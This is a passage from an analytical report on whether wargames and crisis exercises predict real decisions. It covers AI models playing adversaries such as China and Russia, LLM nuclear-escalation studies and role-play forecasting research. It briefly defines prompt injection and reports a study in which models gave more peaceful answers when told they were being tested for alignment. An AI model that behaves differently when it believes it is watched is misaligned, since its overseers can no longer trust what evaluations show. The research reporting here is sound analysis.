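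An AI model can also play the same scenario many times. League and Dawson (2026) estimate in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that AI players can get through hundreds of games in hours. With that many runs, an organiser could measure the effect of changing one line of a briefing. But this would measure the effect on models, which is evidence about governments only if models play as governments do.

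Some organisers use AI models in a smaller role. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars at the US Army War College kept human players but used models to speed up adjudication, according to War Room (2026), the college's journal.

### Ten targets against Red Kraken

In CSIS's Taiwan exercise, set in summer 2027, members of Congress defended the United States against Red Kraken, the AI agent that played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned software and AI: stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics systems, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads. A side won a target if it placed three more tokens there than its opponent.

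| Move | American team | Red Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread its defences over traditional and AI targets | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed | Attacked ports again, along with logistics software and the IT firms that connect shippers, carriers and terminals |
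| 3 | Went on defending many targets | Attacked undefended AI logistics software, to corrupt the data used for scheduling and routing cargo |

CSIS concluded that the agent made the game more realistic and that the exercise showed "how effective a trained agent can be at mimicking Beijing". Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, was also impressed. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) quotes him as unsure whether the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were making full use of such agents.

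The agent adapted, which a scripted second turn can't do, but much of what it did follows from the rules. Suppose each side had 20 tokens and the Americans put two on each of the ten targets. An attacker who has seen this needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four by ignoring the other six. If the Americans leave logistics software undefended, three tokens are enough to win it. A short program with no information about China would find these moves, so Red Kraken's shift to undefended software is weak evidence of how Beijing would act.

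The agent's choice of ports in the first move is more informative, since the rules alone don't favour ports over railways. CSIS points out that the attack resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that has spent years getting into American infrastructure. For the second move, it cites a precedent from Silk Typhoon, another Chinese group, which tried to reach customers through their IT suppliers. However, the agent's training material covered past Chinese operations, so the resemblance is to be expected. The material also included CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy, so its analysts had partly taught the agent to play China as they imagine it.

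CSIS also ran the game only once. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which models changed their decisions in a crisis when someone reworded the prompt or ran it again, so a second game might have begun with an attack on airports. CSIS could have replayed the Americans' three moves against the agent a hundred times that evening and reported how often it chose the ports.

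### A Russia that stayed too calm

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT as the adversary in a crisis game. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The game ran once, over five turns.

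According to Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the institute gave the model a long prompt that assigned weights to Russia's priorities and to institutions such as the foreign ministry and the security services. The prompt also subtracted points for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model had to weigh all this and produce one national decision per turn. A gamemaster checked the decisions for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

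The attachés and four outside Russia experts judged that the model kept up a coherent campaign, and they found its tendency to use deniable pressure familiar. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude, staged media footage and began covert underwater operations. This divided the allies, as a human playing Russia would have wanted. Some allies wanted to keep pushing, while others feared that NATO would lose the public argument.

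The experts mainly complained that this Russia was too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, never had its president contact another leader directly, and never did anything out of proportion. Its moves were well coordinated, with none of the delays, corruption and bad information that hamper real Russian operations. At one point it proposed a UN-hosted environmental conference on the Arctic, which served no apparent goal. It also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy, and it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety convention that doesn't provide for one, as the Latvian attaché noticed.

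Wolfe traces most of this to the prompt. Its penalty for escalation encouraged caution, and it left out Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by only 0.1, too little to change how the model behaved. She suggests adding a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation that would make him take bigger risks.

That would probably satisfy the experts, but it would write their opinion of Vladimir Putin into the instructions. The model would then apply that opinion quickly and consistently, without adding evidence that it is right. The institute also had no group of people play Russia in the same game, so it's hard to say whether the model's faults were worse than those of the retired officer who would otherwise have played the role. Wolfe acknowledges that checking the accuracy of such an adversary is inherently difficult.

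### Models and people in the same crisis

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by giving people and models the same game separately. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams played advisers to the US president during a standoff between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. By the second move, an AI-enabled American weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each set-up of three OpenAI models, which are now long out of date.

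GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine, so the most capable model was no closer to the experts than the weakest. In the first move, all three models were more likely than people to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. In the second move, all three expanded arms production more often than people did. Human teams that began by calming things down turned aggressive in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% to 86% for the models. With 48 teams, the human figure could be off by about 15 points.

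Two other results matter more for replacing human players. Lamparth and colleagues had each model write out the discussion within a team of six, and the imaginary players hardly ever disagreed, even when the instructions told them to. That is a problem for exercises like RAND's, where the discussion is the main product. The researchers also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and this made no significant difference to what the team did. This leaves little reason to trust a model to play a Chinese admiral differently from a Chinese trade minister.

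Newer models still choose differently from people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American graduate students in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and Greenland. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of the 63 first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of the 45 second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

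The fall may be partly an artefact of the method, because the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again, whereas each model had to give its choices for both rounds in one answer. The difference in reasoning had a clearer direction, with the models mostly justifying their choices by stability and cooperation, and seldom by the need to outdo a rival. They agreed with the students most about a wildfire and least about the Arctic, so they seem to be weakest in the contests where organisers most want a substitute for human players. Even perfect agreement with the students would not have shown that the models choose as ministers would.

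### Peaceful or reckless, depending on the instructions

The models in these studies may seem too polite, but those in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) were aggressive. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two invented nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. In 20 of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to surrender.

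No people played Payne's game, so the models have to be compared with history, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By that standard, the models were far more willing to use nuclear weapons and less willing to give ground. But leaders in a real crisis can expect millions of deaths, and people may also be bolder in a game than in office. It would be fairer to compare the models with a group of officials playing the same 21 games. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only once researchers have calibrated them against how people reason.

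Payne's results also varied with the briefing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. He cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, then got a different result. Their AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute and repeatedly avoided war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. Nuclear war followed only when League and Dawson gave that side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They played just a few games of each version. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so nobody knows which difference mattered. To find out, League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times.

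Even a remark unrelated to the crisis can change a model's choices. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 answers. The average was about 21. When he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7, and every model's own average went down. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 with it. Telling a model playing Beijing that the crisis is only an exercise may also make it less aggressive, though no one knows whether it does.

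An organiser can make the adversary cautious or reckless by changing a few lines, and needs evidence from outside the game to judge which is right. Running more games doesn't help because, as League and Dawson point out, every copy of a model has the same bias. A thousand games would give a very precise result that is still biased, and they wouldn't reveal the bias. Using several models helps only partly, because in the study by Solopova and colleagues the models resembled one another slightly more than they resembled people.

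### How could anyone tell that it plays like Beijing?

The easiest way to check whether Red Kraken's training on Chinese material affects its play would be to compare it with other models. CSIS could rerun the game with a model that lacks this training and with one trained on Russian operations, giving both the same American moves. If all three models attacked the ports and then the undefended software, the Chinese material made no difference. If only Red Kraken did, the training changed its play, though not necessarily for the better.

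As a harder test, CSIS could train the agent on the first 120 of 150 recorded operations and have it predict which of ten kinds of target each of the last 30 hit. Random guessing would get about three right. But if a third of all operations hit the same kind of target, always naming that kind would get about ten right, so the agent would have to do better than that. The last 30 operations would also have to postdate the underlying model's training data, which might otherwise include news reports about them.

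Passing such a test would be real evidence of a model's accuracy, but mostly about peacetime behavior. The record includes only operations that somebody discovered. Many were espionage or preparation for later operations, and none took place during a war over Taiwan. Published doctrine is also an imperfect guide, since armies write some of it for foreign readers.

Researchers can study past crises in which states chose between backing down and fighting. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a dispute over Greenland with a database of how states behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. However, models' training data includes this history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats what happened in the past would do well on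 a historical test but badly in a new crisis. Organisers could change the names and a few important facts to see whether the model's choices change when they should.

Finally, specialists on China could judge a set of moves, half made by the agent and half by human players, without knowing which were which. Wolfe's reviewers knew they were assessing an AI, and may have been looking for machine-like logic. If specialists couldn't tell the difference, the agent would be a fair replacement for the people who usually play China. That still wouldn't show that the agent plays as Beijing would, because the human players may be wrong about Beijing too.

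Stephen Worman, who directs RAND's gaming centre, and his colleague Bryan Rooney make a similar point in *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (Defense One, April 2025). A human stand-in already differs from the real adversary, and using a machine adds further differences, which its confident answers can hide. They consider AI reasonably safe for well-understood questions, where organisers can check the results by other means, but warn that using it to impersonate an enemy leader risks a "mirage of knowledge". Models have improved enormously since then and should make fewer mistakes about Polish gas, but there is still no standard of comparison.

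### Jobs that don't require a perfect imitation

CSIS wants Congress to test the provisions of a bill against such agents during drafting. This could expose flaws in a proposed defence. If an agent finds a way around the defence and engineers confirm that it exists, it doesn't matter whether Beijing would have thought of it. But an agent's failure to find a flaw wouldn't show that the defence has none.

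The same reasoning supports using AI players in training. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) argues that models are better suited to educational games than to simulations meant to support predictions, provided that someone checks their facts. An attaché with 30 minutes to answer a legal claim invented by an AI playing Russia gets useful practice, even if the Russian government would have invented a different claim.

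Organisers could also run a scenario with models before running it with people. A few hundred AI games might show that the outcome nearly always depends on one decision, such as whether to warn China about escaped agents. The organisers could then build their two hours with real officials around that decision, and the officials could still raise anything the models had missed.

A model can also take part in an exercise as an AI assistant, the one role that doesn't require it to imitate a person. League and Dawson expect that people and AI systems will increasingly make strategic decisions together. If ministers will have an AI assistant open during a real emergency, they should have the same one during the exercise, with the same access to documents. Organisers could give it to half the groups and see whether those groups decide faster, argue less or accept a wrong answer about who launched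 the attack.

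## Do people in simulations act as they would in a real crisis?

Officials in an exercise can have a realistic briefing and the right documents and still make a decision they would never make in office. Predictive validity is how closely behaviour in a simulation matches behaviour in the real event. The most direct way to measure it is to have people act out a real dispute without telling them which one it is, then compare their decision with the actual one. Two forecasting researchers, Scott Armstrong and Kesten Green, did this for years, mostly with students and mostly with business disputes.

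### Acting out real disputes

In the sessions described in *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001), participants spent 20 minutes reading about their role and preparing. Two opposing pairs then met across a table, for example as football club owners and players arguing over pay, and negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time. Afterwards, each person wrote down what the group had decided, or what it would have decided with more time. Other participants only read about the dispute and predicted the outcome from a list of options.

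Across five disputes, role-play matched the real decision in 56% of 143 predictions. Opinions matched it in 16% of 172, below the 25% expected from picking options at random. In most of the disputes, the opinions Armstrong calls "expert" came from participants in the same pool, who gave an opinion on one dispute and acted out another.

Green brought in specialists. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, had 21 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, predict six real decisions. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 28% for people using their own judgement and 64% for role-play. Critics suggested that he had picked disputes that didn't suit game theory. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had themselves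 tried to predict, and dropped one in which the opposing sides never met. The combined results, in percentages of correct forecasts, were:

| Dispute | Random choice | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play by students (forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a Dutch museum | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 (14) |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 (10) |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 (12) |
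| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 (10) |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 (17) |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 (10) |
| Iraq and Syria near war over water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 (10) |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 (22) |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 (105) |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight disputes. Predicting the decision that role-play groups chose most often in each dispute would have been right in seven of the eight. Predicting the game theorists' most common forecast would have been right in three. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, managers, police educators and others typically expected game theorists to do better, guessing that they would get 50% right and student role-players 40%.

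The advantage seems to come from the interaction. Armstrong gave 48 pairs of participants the role descriptions and asked them to discuss two of the disputes from the decision makers' point of view, without acting them out. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles. Green and Armstrong (2009), in *Role thinking*, repeated this with nine conflicts and found that imagining the other side's position barely improved predictions. Naval postgraduate students got 31% right and second-year university students 33%, compared with 28% expected by chance and 60% for groups that acted out the roles.

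This matters for RAND's AI exercises, in which all the players are on the American side. When players in Two Moonshots predicted how Beijing would react, they were doing what the naval postgraduates did, and their predictions are probably about as reliable.

Players' choices in their own role may be better evidence. In one of Armstrong's cases, 83 groups in 12 countries played the board of the drug company Upjohn, and nobody played the government. The US Food and Drug Administration had recommended taking Upjohn's drug Panalba off the market, after an unbiased group of medical scientists had unanimously decided against the drug. None of the groups withdrew it, and 76% did what Upjohn had done, which was to keep selling the drug and fight the ban. Only 34% of the 64 people asked to predict the outcome, mostly economists, expected that.

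In the same case, people decided differently alone than in groups. When other researchers asked 44 people to vote as absent board members, 39% wanted to withdraw Panalba, but when participants met as boards, no board chose to withdraw it. A government that surveys its ministers one by one about a shutdown may therefore get a different answer than they would give as a cabinet.

### Objections to the role-play results

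Eight disputes are a small sample. If role-play predicted only 53% of all disputes correctly, it would still get at least seven out of eight right about one time in 20. Only one of the eight, the water dispute of 1975, was an international crisis with troops at a border. Game theorists also predicted that dispute best, so it provides little evidence about whether role-play has a special advantage in such crises.

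The choice of disputes may have favoured role-play. Armstrong warns that researchers tend to pick cases with surprising endings, which makes ordinary opinion look less accurate than it is. Green partly checked for this by separating the disputes that game theorists had found easy from the hard ones. Role-play reduced their errors by about the same proportion in both groups, 49% and 45%. But this check doesn't show how role-play would do on disputes that ended as everyone expected, because researchers rarely write those up.

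Hindsight may also have affected the results, because the list of possible decisions for six of the eight disputes was drawn up after the outcome was known. A writer who knows that a strike took place may describe the dispute in a way that makes a strike seem more likely. But the game theorists read the same descriptions, so hindsight could explain the role-players' advantage only if it helped the role-players more. Role-play was also right 60% and 82% of the time in the two disputes where the list was written before the outcome was known, so hindsight is unlikely to explain the whole result.

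The percentages make the scoring look more exact than it was. Green asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, and in three of the eight disputes most of them thought no option matched entirely. The ranking was the same when the forecasts were scored by how useful they would have been, with role-play getting 6.6 points out of ten, game theorists 4.3 and a random choice 4.1.

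The game theorist Gary Bolton argued that an organiser needs game theory to design a role-play in the first place, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about the debate. Green acknowledges that there is no sign that his experts built formal models. He tested game theorists' quick judgements, often made in less than 40 minutes, rather than formal game-theoretic analysis. This distinction matters for choosing between the methods but doesn't make the role-players less accurate.

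The more serious weakness is that few people have done this work. Armstrong defended Green's design in his commentary *Assessing Game Theory*, but he is Green's co-author, and several of the disputes came from Armstrong's earlier studies. In 2005 Green could find no comparable tests by anyone else, and there still seems to be no independent replication.

Even if the results are right, they cover a narrow kind of event. Armstrong expects role-play to work best when two parties in conflict face a large change. With many parties, it may lose its advantage. Washington and Lee University in Virginia has held mock conventions since 1908 to predict whom the party out of office would nominate for president. In the 12 elections up to 1984 that also had opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times. An AI emergency could involve several companies, a dozen governments and an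 AI system whose behaviour no player knows how to imitate, so it looks more like the conventions than the football dispute.

Planners can also forecast decisions by studying similar past cases. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts who did this in a structured way got 45% of their forecasts right, while experts without a formal method got about a third right. Using past cases is cheaper than role-play, but few of them resemble a crisis involving an AI that nobody controls.

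### Wargames as experiments

No one can check a nuclear wargame in Green's way because, as the defence website War on the Rocks points out, there has never been a nuclear war between states to compare it with. Exercises about losing control of a very powerful AI have the same problem. Researchers can still learn something by running the same game many times and changing one thing for some of the teams. If an invented crisis makes every team a little too bold, the difference between the two sets of teams may still hold, even though neither set behaves quite as a real cabinet would.

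Most wargames don't allow this. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues observe in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-offs built for exploration, and that organisers may not collect data rigorously.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a large experimental crisis game about cyber weapons, played by 580 people in 115 teams at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented nuclear power whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 kinds of action. The game took about three hours. There was no opponent or adjudication, so every team faced the same events.

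The researchers varied two cards. One told a team whether it could hack its neighbour's nuclear control system, and the other told it whether the neighbour could hack the team's system. Many scholars had predicted that vulnerable teams would panic and strike first, before they lost the ability to strike.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, scenario 1 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
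|---|---|---|
| A way to hack the neighbour | 41% | 21% |
| A way to hack the neighbour, and a weakness of its own | 38% | 11% |
| Only a weakness of its own | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The vulnerable teams didn't panic, and many of their players said the weakness had made them more restrained because they could no longer be sure their weapons would work. The teams that could hack the other side went furthest. In the second scenario, more than four-fifths of them used the hack, often as part of a wider attack on the neighbour's nuclear forces. About 30% of the teams without the hack included it in their plans anyway.

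Each condition had about a quarter of the teams, so 21% means roughly five teams and 11% roughly three. That is too few to say whether a team's own weakness held back those that also had the hack. The difference between teams with and without the hack is much better supported. If the hack made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance that the teams that used nuclear weapons would all have it or all lack it.

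The card may have made the effect larger than it would be in reality. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a more powerful tool than a state would be likely to have, with "a high probability of success". A real president would hear that claim from a general and could ask an intelligence chief to challenge it. The researchers were also worried by something the headline numbers don't show: some of the vulnerable teams handed the decision to launch to lower commanders or to an automatic system, so that a hack couldn't stop them from retaliating.

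In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used an online game called SIGNAL to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as precise, low-yield warheads, make people more willing to cross the nuclear threshold. The nuclear powers had tailored weapons in 216 games and only traditional nuclear weapons in another 210. The game's rules decided the results of moves, without an umpire. The researchers also presented scenarios from the game to people in a survey.

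*Evidence of the unthinkable* reports that tailored weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but that the effect in the game was smaller and could not be distinguished from chance. With about 210 games on each side, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of 14 percentage points but could easily have missed one of five. Neither result can be checked against a real nuclear war, so we don't know which is closer to the truth. The difference between them is a reason to be cautious about polls that ask officials what they would do if an AI escaped, since their answers may change once they have to act and live with the consequences for a few turns.

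In one such experiment, run in early 2023 for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, players with at least ten years in national security faced a crisis with a rival great power. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far the rival had built AI into its security apparatus, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. The finding concerns AI as a tool in an ordinary crisis, and AI tools were far weaker then than they are now.

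### Do officials decide differently from students?

Most of the evidence from role-play suggests that students and officials behave alike, which would let organisers recruit students and run hundreds of sessions. Armstrong cites a 1977 review of political role-playing that found similar results with experts and novices, and he advises recruiting people who resemble the real decision makers only if it is cheap. Among Green's game theorists, those with less than five years' experience did slightly better than the rest, at 38% against 29%.

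The data published with the cyber game allow a closer comparison, although the researchers did not design the game for it. In the second scenario, 39 of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert put their nuclear forces on alert, as did 40 of the 49 teams without one. Six teams with an expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three teams without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Military officers may react differently from other players. The players in Norway and Argentina were mostly naval officers, and all 17 of their teams went on nuclear alert in the second scenario, compared with 62 of the other 80. In the first scenario, nine of their 17 teams did so, compared with 29 of the other 98. Military training could explain the difference, but few of these players were American and all had come from the same kind of reunion, which could also explain it. If their profession is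 the cause, an exercise full of officers would make a government look quicker to raise the alarm than an exercise full of economists.

Expertise also matters little in these games, because a booklet contains everything a player needs to know about the invented country. Students are therefore better substitutes in an experiment about risk than in an exercise meant to find gaps in authority, where players have to know what real agencies can do.

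An organiser might also want to know whether people who do well in an exercise will do well in office. The closest evidence Armstrong reports comes from 57 soldiers entering a US Army school for recruiters. Their performance in five role-playing exercises had an average correlation of 0.27 with their later success in training, compared with 0.02 for experienced recruiters' first impressions. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the differences in their training success, so exercise results could help in choosing a crisis manager but would be a poor reason to dismiss one.

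### Wargames and the wars that followed

Role-playing in national security is older than these experiments. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) traces political-military games to RAND in the 1950s, where mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about how to study the effect of nuclear weapons on war and politics. Supporters of wargames usually argue from history, and they often cite the same three cases.

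In 1964 the Pentagon simulated American policy in Vietnam in its Sigma games. According to Armstrong's retelling of an account by the journalist David Halberstam, high-ranking officers tested a bombing campaign against North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing would be better than either. President Johnson chose limited bombing, and it failed.

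That is a success, since the players reached a specific and unwelcome conclusion before the event. But some people reached it without a game, including George Ball, the under secretary of state, who was already arguing in 1964 that bombing would not make North Vietnam give in. We would need to know what the officers believed just before they played to show that the game added anything. The case also shows that an accurate exercise can have no effect on the decision it was meant to inform.

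Between the world wars, the US Naval War College played a war against Japan more than 100 times. The games had a mixed record as predictions, and with so many versions, some were bound to resemble what happened. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that nothing in the real war had surprised the navy except the kamikaze attacks at the end. But Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor also caught the fleet at anchor, and in the night battles of 1942 American captains lost ships to Japanese torpedoes with a much longer range than they had thought possible. The games probably did succeed as training, by teaching a generation of officers how hard it would be to supply a fleet across the Pacific.

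In Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that cost about $250 million, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the forces of an invented Gulf state. He sent orders by motorcycle so that nobody could intercept them, then attacked first with missiles and small boats and sank much of the American fleet. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he stepped down as commander in protest.

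Critics see the restart as a refusal to hear bad news. They could be right, but the organisers also had a practical reason. Thousands of real troops were waiting to rehearse a landing that couldn't happen without a fleet. After the restart, however, the exercise could no longer show whether the American plan would beat an opponent free to choose its own tactics. Van Riper's attack exposed a weakness that engineers could check, but it isn't a confirmed prediction. The next war in the Gulf, against Iraq in 2003, involved no such attack on the fleet.

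Stories like these are weak evidence that games predict real crises, because people remember the games that came true. Suppose organisers hold 200 games, and each has a 5% chance of resembling a later crisis by luck. About ten will look prophetic, and people will forget the other 190. People can also interpret a scenario loosely after the event, so a game about an attack on a port can seem to have foreseen an attack on an airport.

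The same selection problem affects smaller anecdotes. Green opens his 2002 paper with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives role-played their competitors in a newly opened market. They found the result so odd that they ignored it, and a manager later said that the game had foretold the future, "as we were to find out to our cost". Because the paper is about the accuracy of role-play, Green was unlikely to open with a case in which it had been wrong.

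Washington and Lee's mock conventions are better evidence than any of these stories, because the students made a prediction each time and someone checked it against the result. Up to 1984 they had named 13 of 18 candidates correctly. Organisers of AI exercises could build a similar record by writing down, before the players leave, what the session implies about the next real incident, such as that a developer will take more than a day to tell the government. A third party could keep these predictions and publish how many were correct.

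### What four or ten sessions can prove

Organisers often report that something happened in every session, but how much this shows depends on the number of sessions. If a share *p* of all possible groups would do something, the chance that *n* independent groups all do it is *p*ⁿ. A common standard is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. The lowest remaining value is *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

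If the groups in all four sessions of Robot Insurgency doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, the true share of groups with that doubt could still, by this calculation, be as low as 47%.

| Sessions, all with the same result | Lowest plausible share of groups | An exercise with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | CSIS's Taiwan exercise |
| 3 | 37% | European exercises |
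| 4 | 47% | Robot Insurgency |
| 6 | 61% | Two Moonshots |
| 10 | 74% | Viral Uplift |
| 29 | 90% | – |
| 59 | 95% | – |

The formula also works for things that never happen in the sessions. If no group in four sessions proposes telling China about an escaped AI, up to 53% of groups might still do so. None of the 115 teams used nuclear weapons in the first scenario of the cyber game, which puts the share of teams that would use them in that scenario below about 2.6%, a much tighter limit than four sessions can give.

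These figures are the best case, because they assume independent sessions. The same facilitator may run all of them, and the players may work in the same few buildings in Washington and read the same newsletters. If two groups were always going to agree, the second adds no evidence. Four sessions might then provide only as much evidence as two, and the lowest plausible share would fall from 47% to 22%.

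Repeating an identical exercise also can't show whether the results depend on its wording. Armstrong suggests running about ten sessions, with five groups reading one description of the situation and five reading another written separately. If the results differ between the two descriptions, the organisers should write more versions. The order in which people read the materials can matter too. In one experiment he cites, 47 pairs of people read their role before the facts of a legal case and 47 pairs read it afterwards, and the two sets of pairs reached different outcomes.

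These calculations show an organiser only how other groups would behave in the same exercise. Whether a cabinet would do the same in a real crisis depends on what the exercise leaves out.

### What a room leaves out

Players in an exercise know that nobody will die. The best evidence on whether this changes how they act comes from studies comparing people who believed a situation was real with people who were pretending. In one study that Armstrong describes, some jurors thought their verdict would settle an actual case of academic misconduct, while 117 others knew it wouldn't. None of the pretend juries convicted, and only one in 12 of the "real" ones did.

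Another study re-enacted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. In the original, 65% obeyed to the end. When 30 people acted out the experiment knowing it was pretence, 80% did. With so few people, the gap could be chance, and both figures are far above the 1% that a group of psychology students had predicted. By Armstrong's count, pretending gave similar results in seven of eight such comparisons.

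People who are only acting can behave surprisingly like people who are not. But nobody in these studies feared for their own life or family, as a minister might if the power failed across the capital. A good game does hold people's attention, but that doesn't mean they feel afraid. When Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to players and survey respondents, 97.5% of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73% of the respondents.

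The effects of fatigue are easier to predict, because researchers can study them without an emergency. In laboratory tests, people who have been awake for about 17 hours perform some tasks as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, which is over the legal driving limit in some countries. Officials are usually rested during a two-hour exercise on a weekday afternoon, but in a real crisis, the meeting about whether to cut off a data centre may be their fourth of the night. The role-play studies lasted 80 minutes at most, so they can't show how much fatigue would change the decision.

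Career risk is harder to study. A player who disconnects nine hospitals won't face an inquiry, and may be bolder as a result. Gambling experiments support this, since people tend to become more cautious as real winnings grow, but much less so when the money is imaginary. But a role alone can make people act as an institution would. The people who played Upjohn's board defended its profits, although none had a salary or reputation there to protect. The strength of this effect may depend on the instructions, because people asked what they would do themselves can choose differently from people asked what the real official would do. Armstrong recommends running some sessions each way and trusting the result less if the two sets of sessions differ.

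Exercises also compress time. When President Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, he and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike. They argued for most of a week before he settled on a naval blockade. A two-hour exercise on the first afternoon would probably have ended with a decision to strike. In RAND's sessions, players have at most one evening to argue about a scenario that spans a week, and they cannot sleep on a decision, read a legal opinion or hear from an ally who has changed their mind.

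These omissions don't all bias the results in the same direction. Players may be bolder than real officials because they don't fear for their jobs, and hastier because they don't have days to reconsider. They are also well rested, so they may notice mistakes that tired officials would miss. An organiser therefore can't correct the results by assuming that a real cabinet would be more careful. The organiser can easily measure the effect of delay by phoning each player two days later, before they have seen anyone else's answer, and asking whether they would still send the president the same advice.

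## Do exercises improve the response to real emergencies?

An exercise can reveal a weakness that nobody then fixes. Official inquiries found that players in exercises held before Hurricane Katrina and the COVID-19 pandemic had correctly identified many of the problems that later arose, and that governments had left many of them unfixed.

Three large exercises show how this happens. The US Senate's homeland security committee describes the first in *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of its report *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the second and described it in its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). The third, Exercise Cygnus, takes up much of a chapter in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*.

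| Exercise | Players | Invented event | Forecast deaths | Time until the real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | More than 300 people from federal, state, local and volunteer agencies | A slow Category 3 hurricane floods New Orleans | 67,000 | 13 months |
| Crimson Contagion, August 2019 | 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many others | Flu pandemic that began in China, 47 days after the first US case | 586,000 in the US | 5 months |
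| Cygnus, October 2016 | More than 950 people from across the UK | Flu pandemic in its seventh week | 200,000 to 400,000 in the UK | 39 months |

These cases probably make exercises look worse than they are. Parliaments and congressional committees investigate disasters, so they see the weaknesses that governments failed to fix. If a city improves its evacuation plan after an exercise and a hurricane then kills nobody, there may be no inquiry to record the improvement.

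### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

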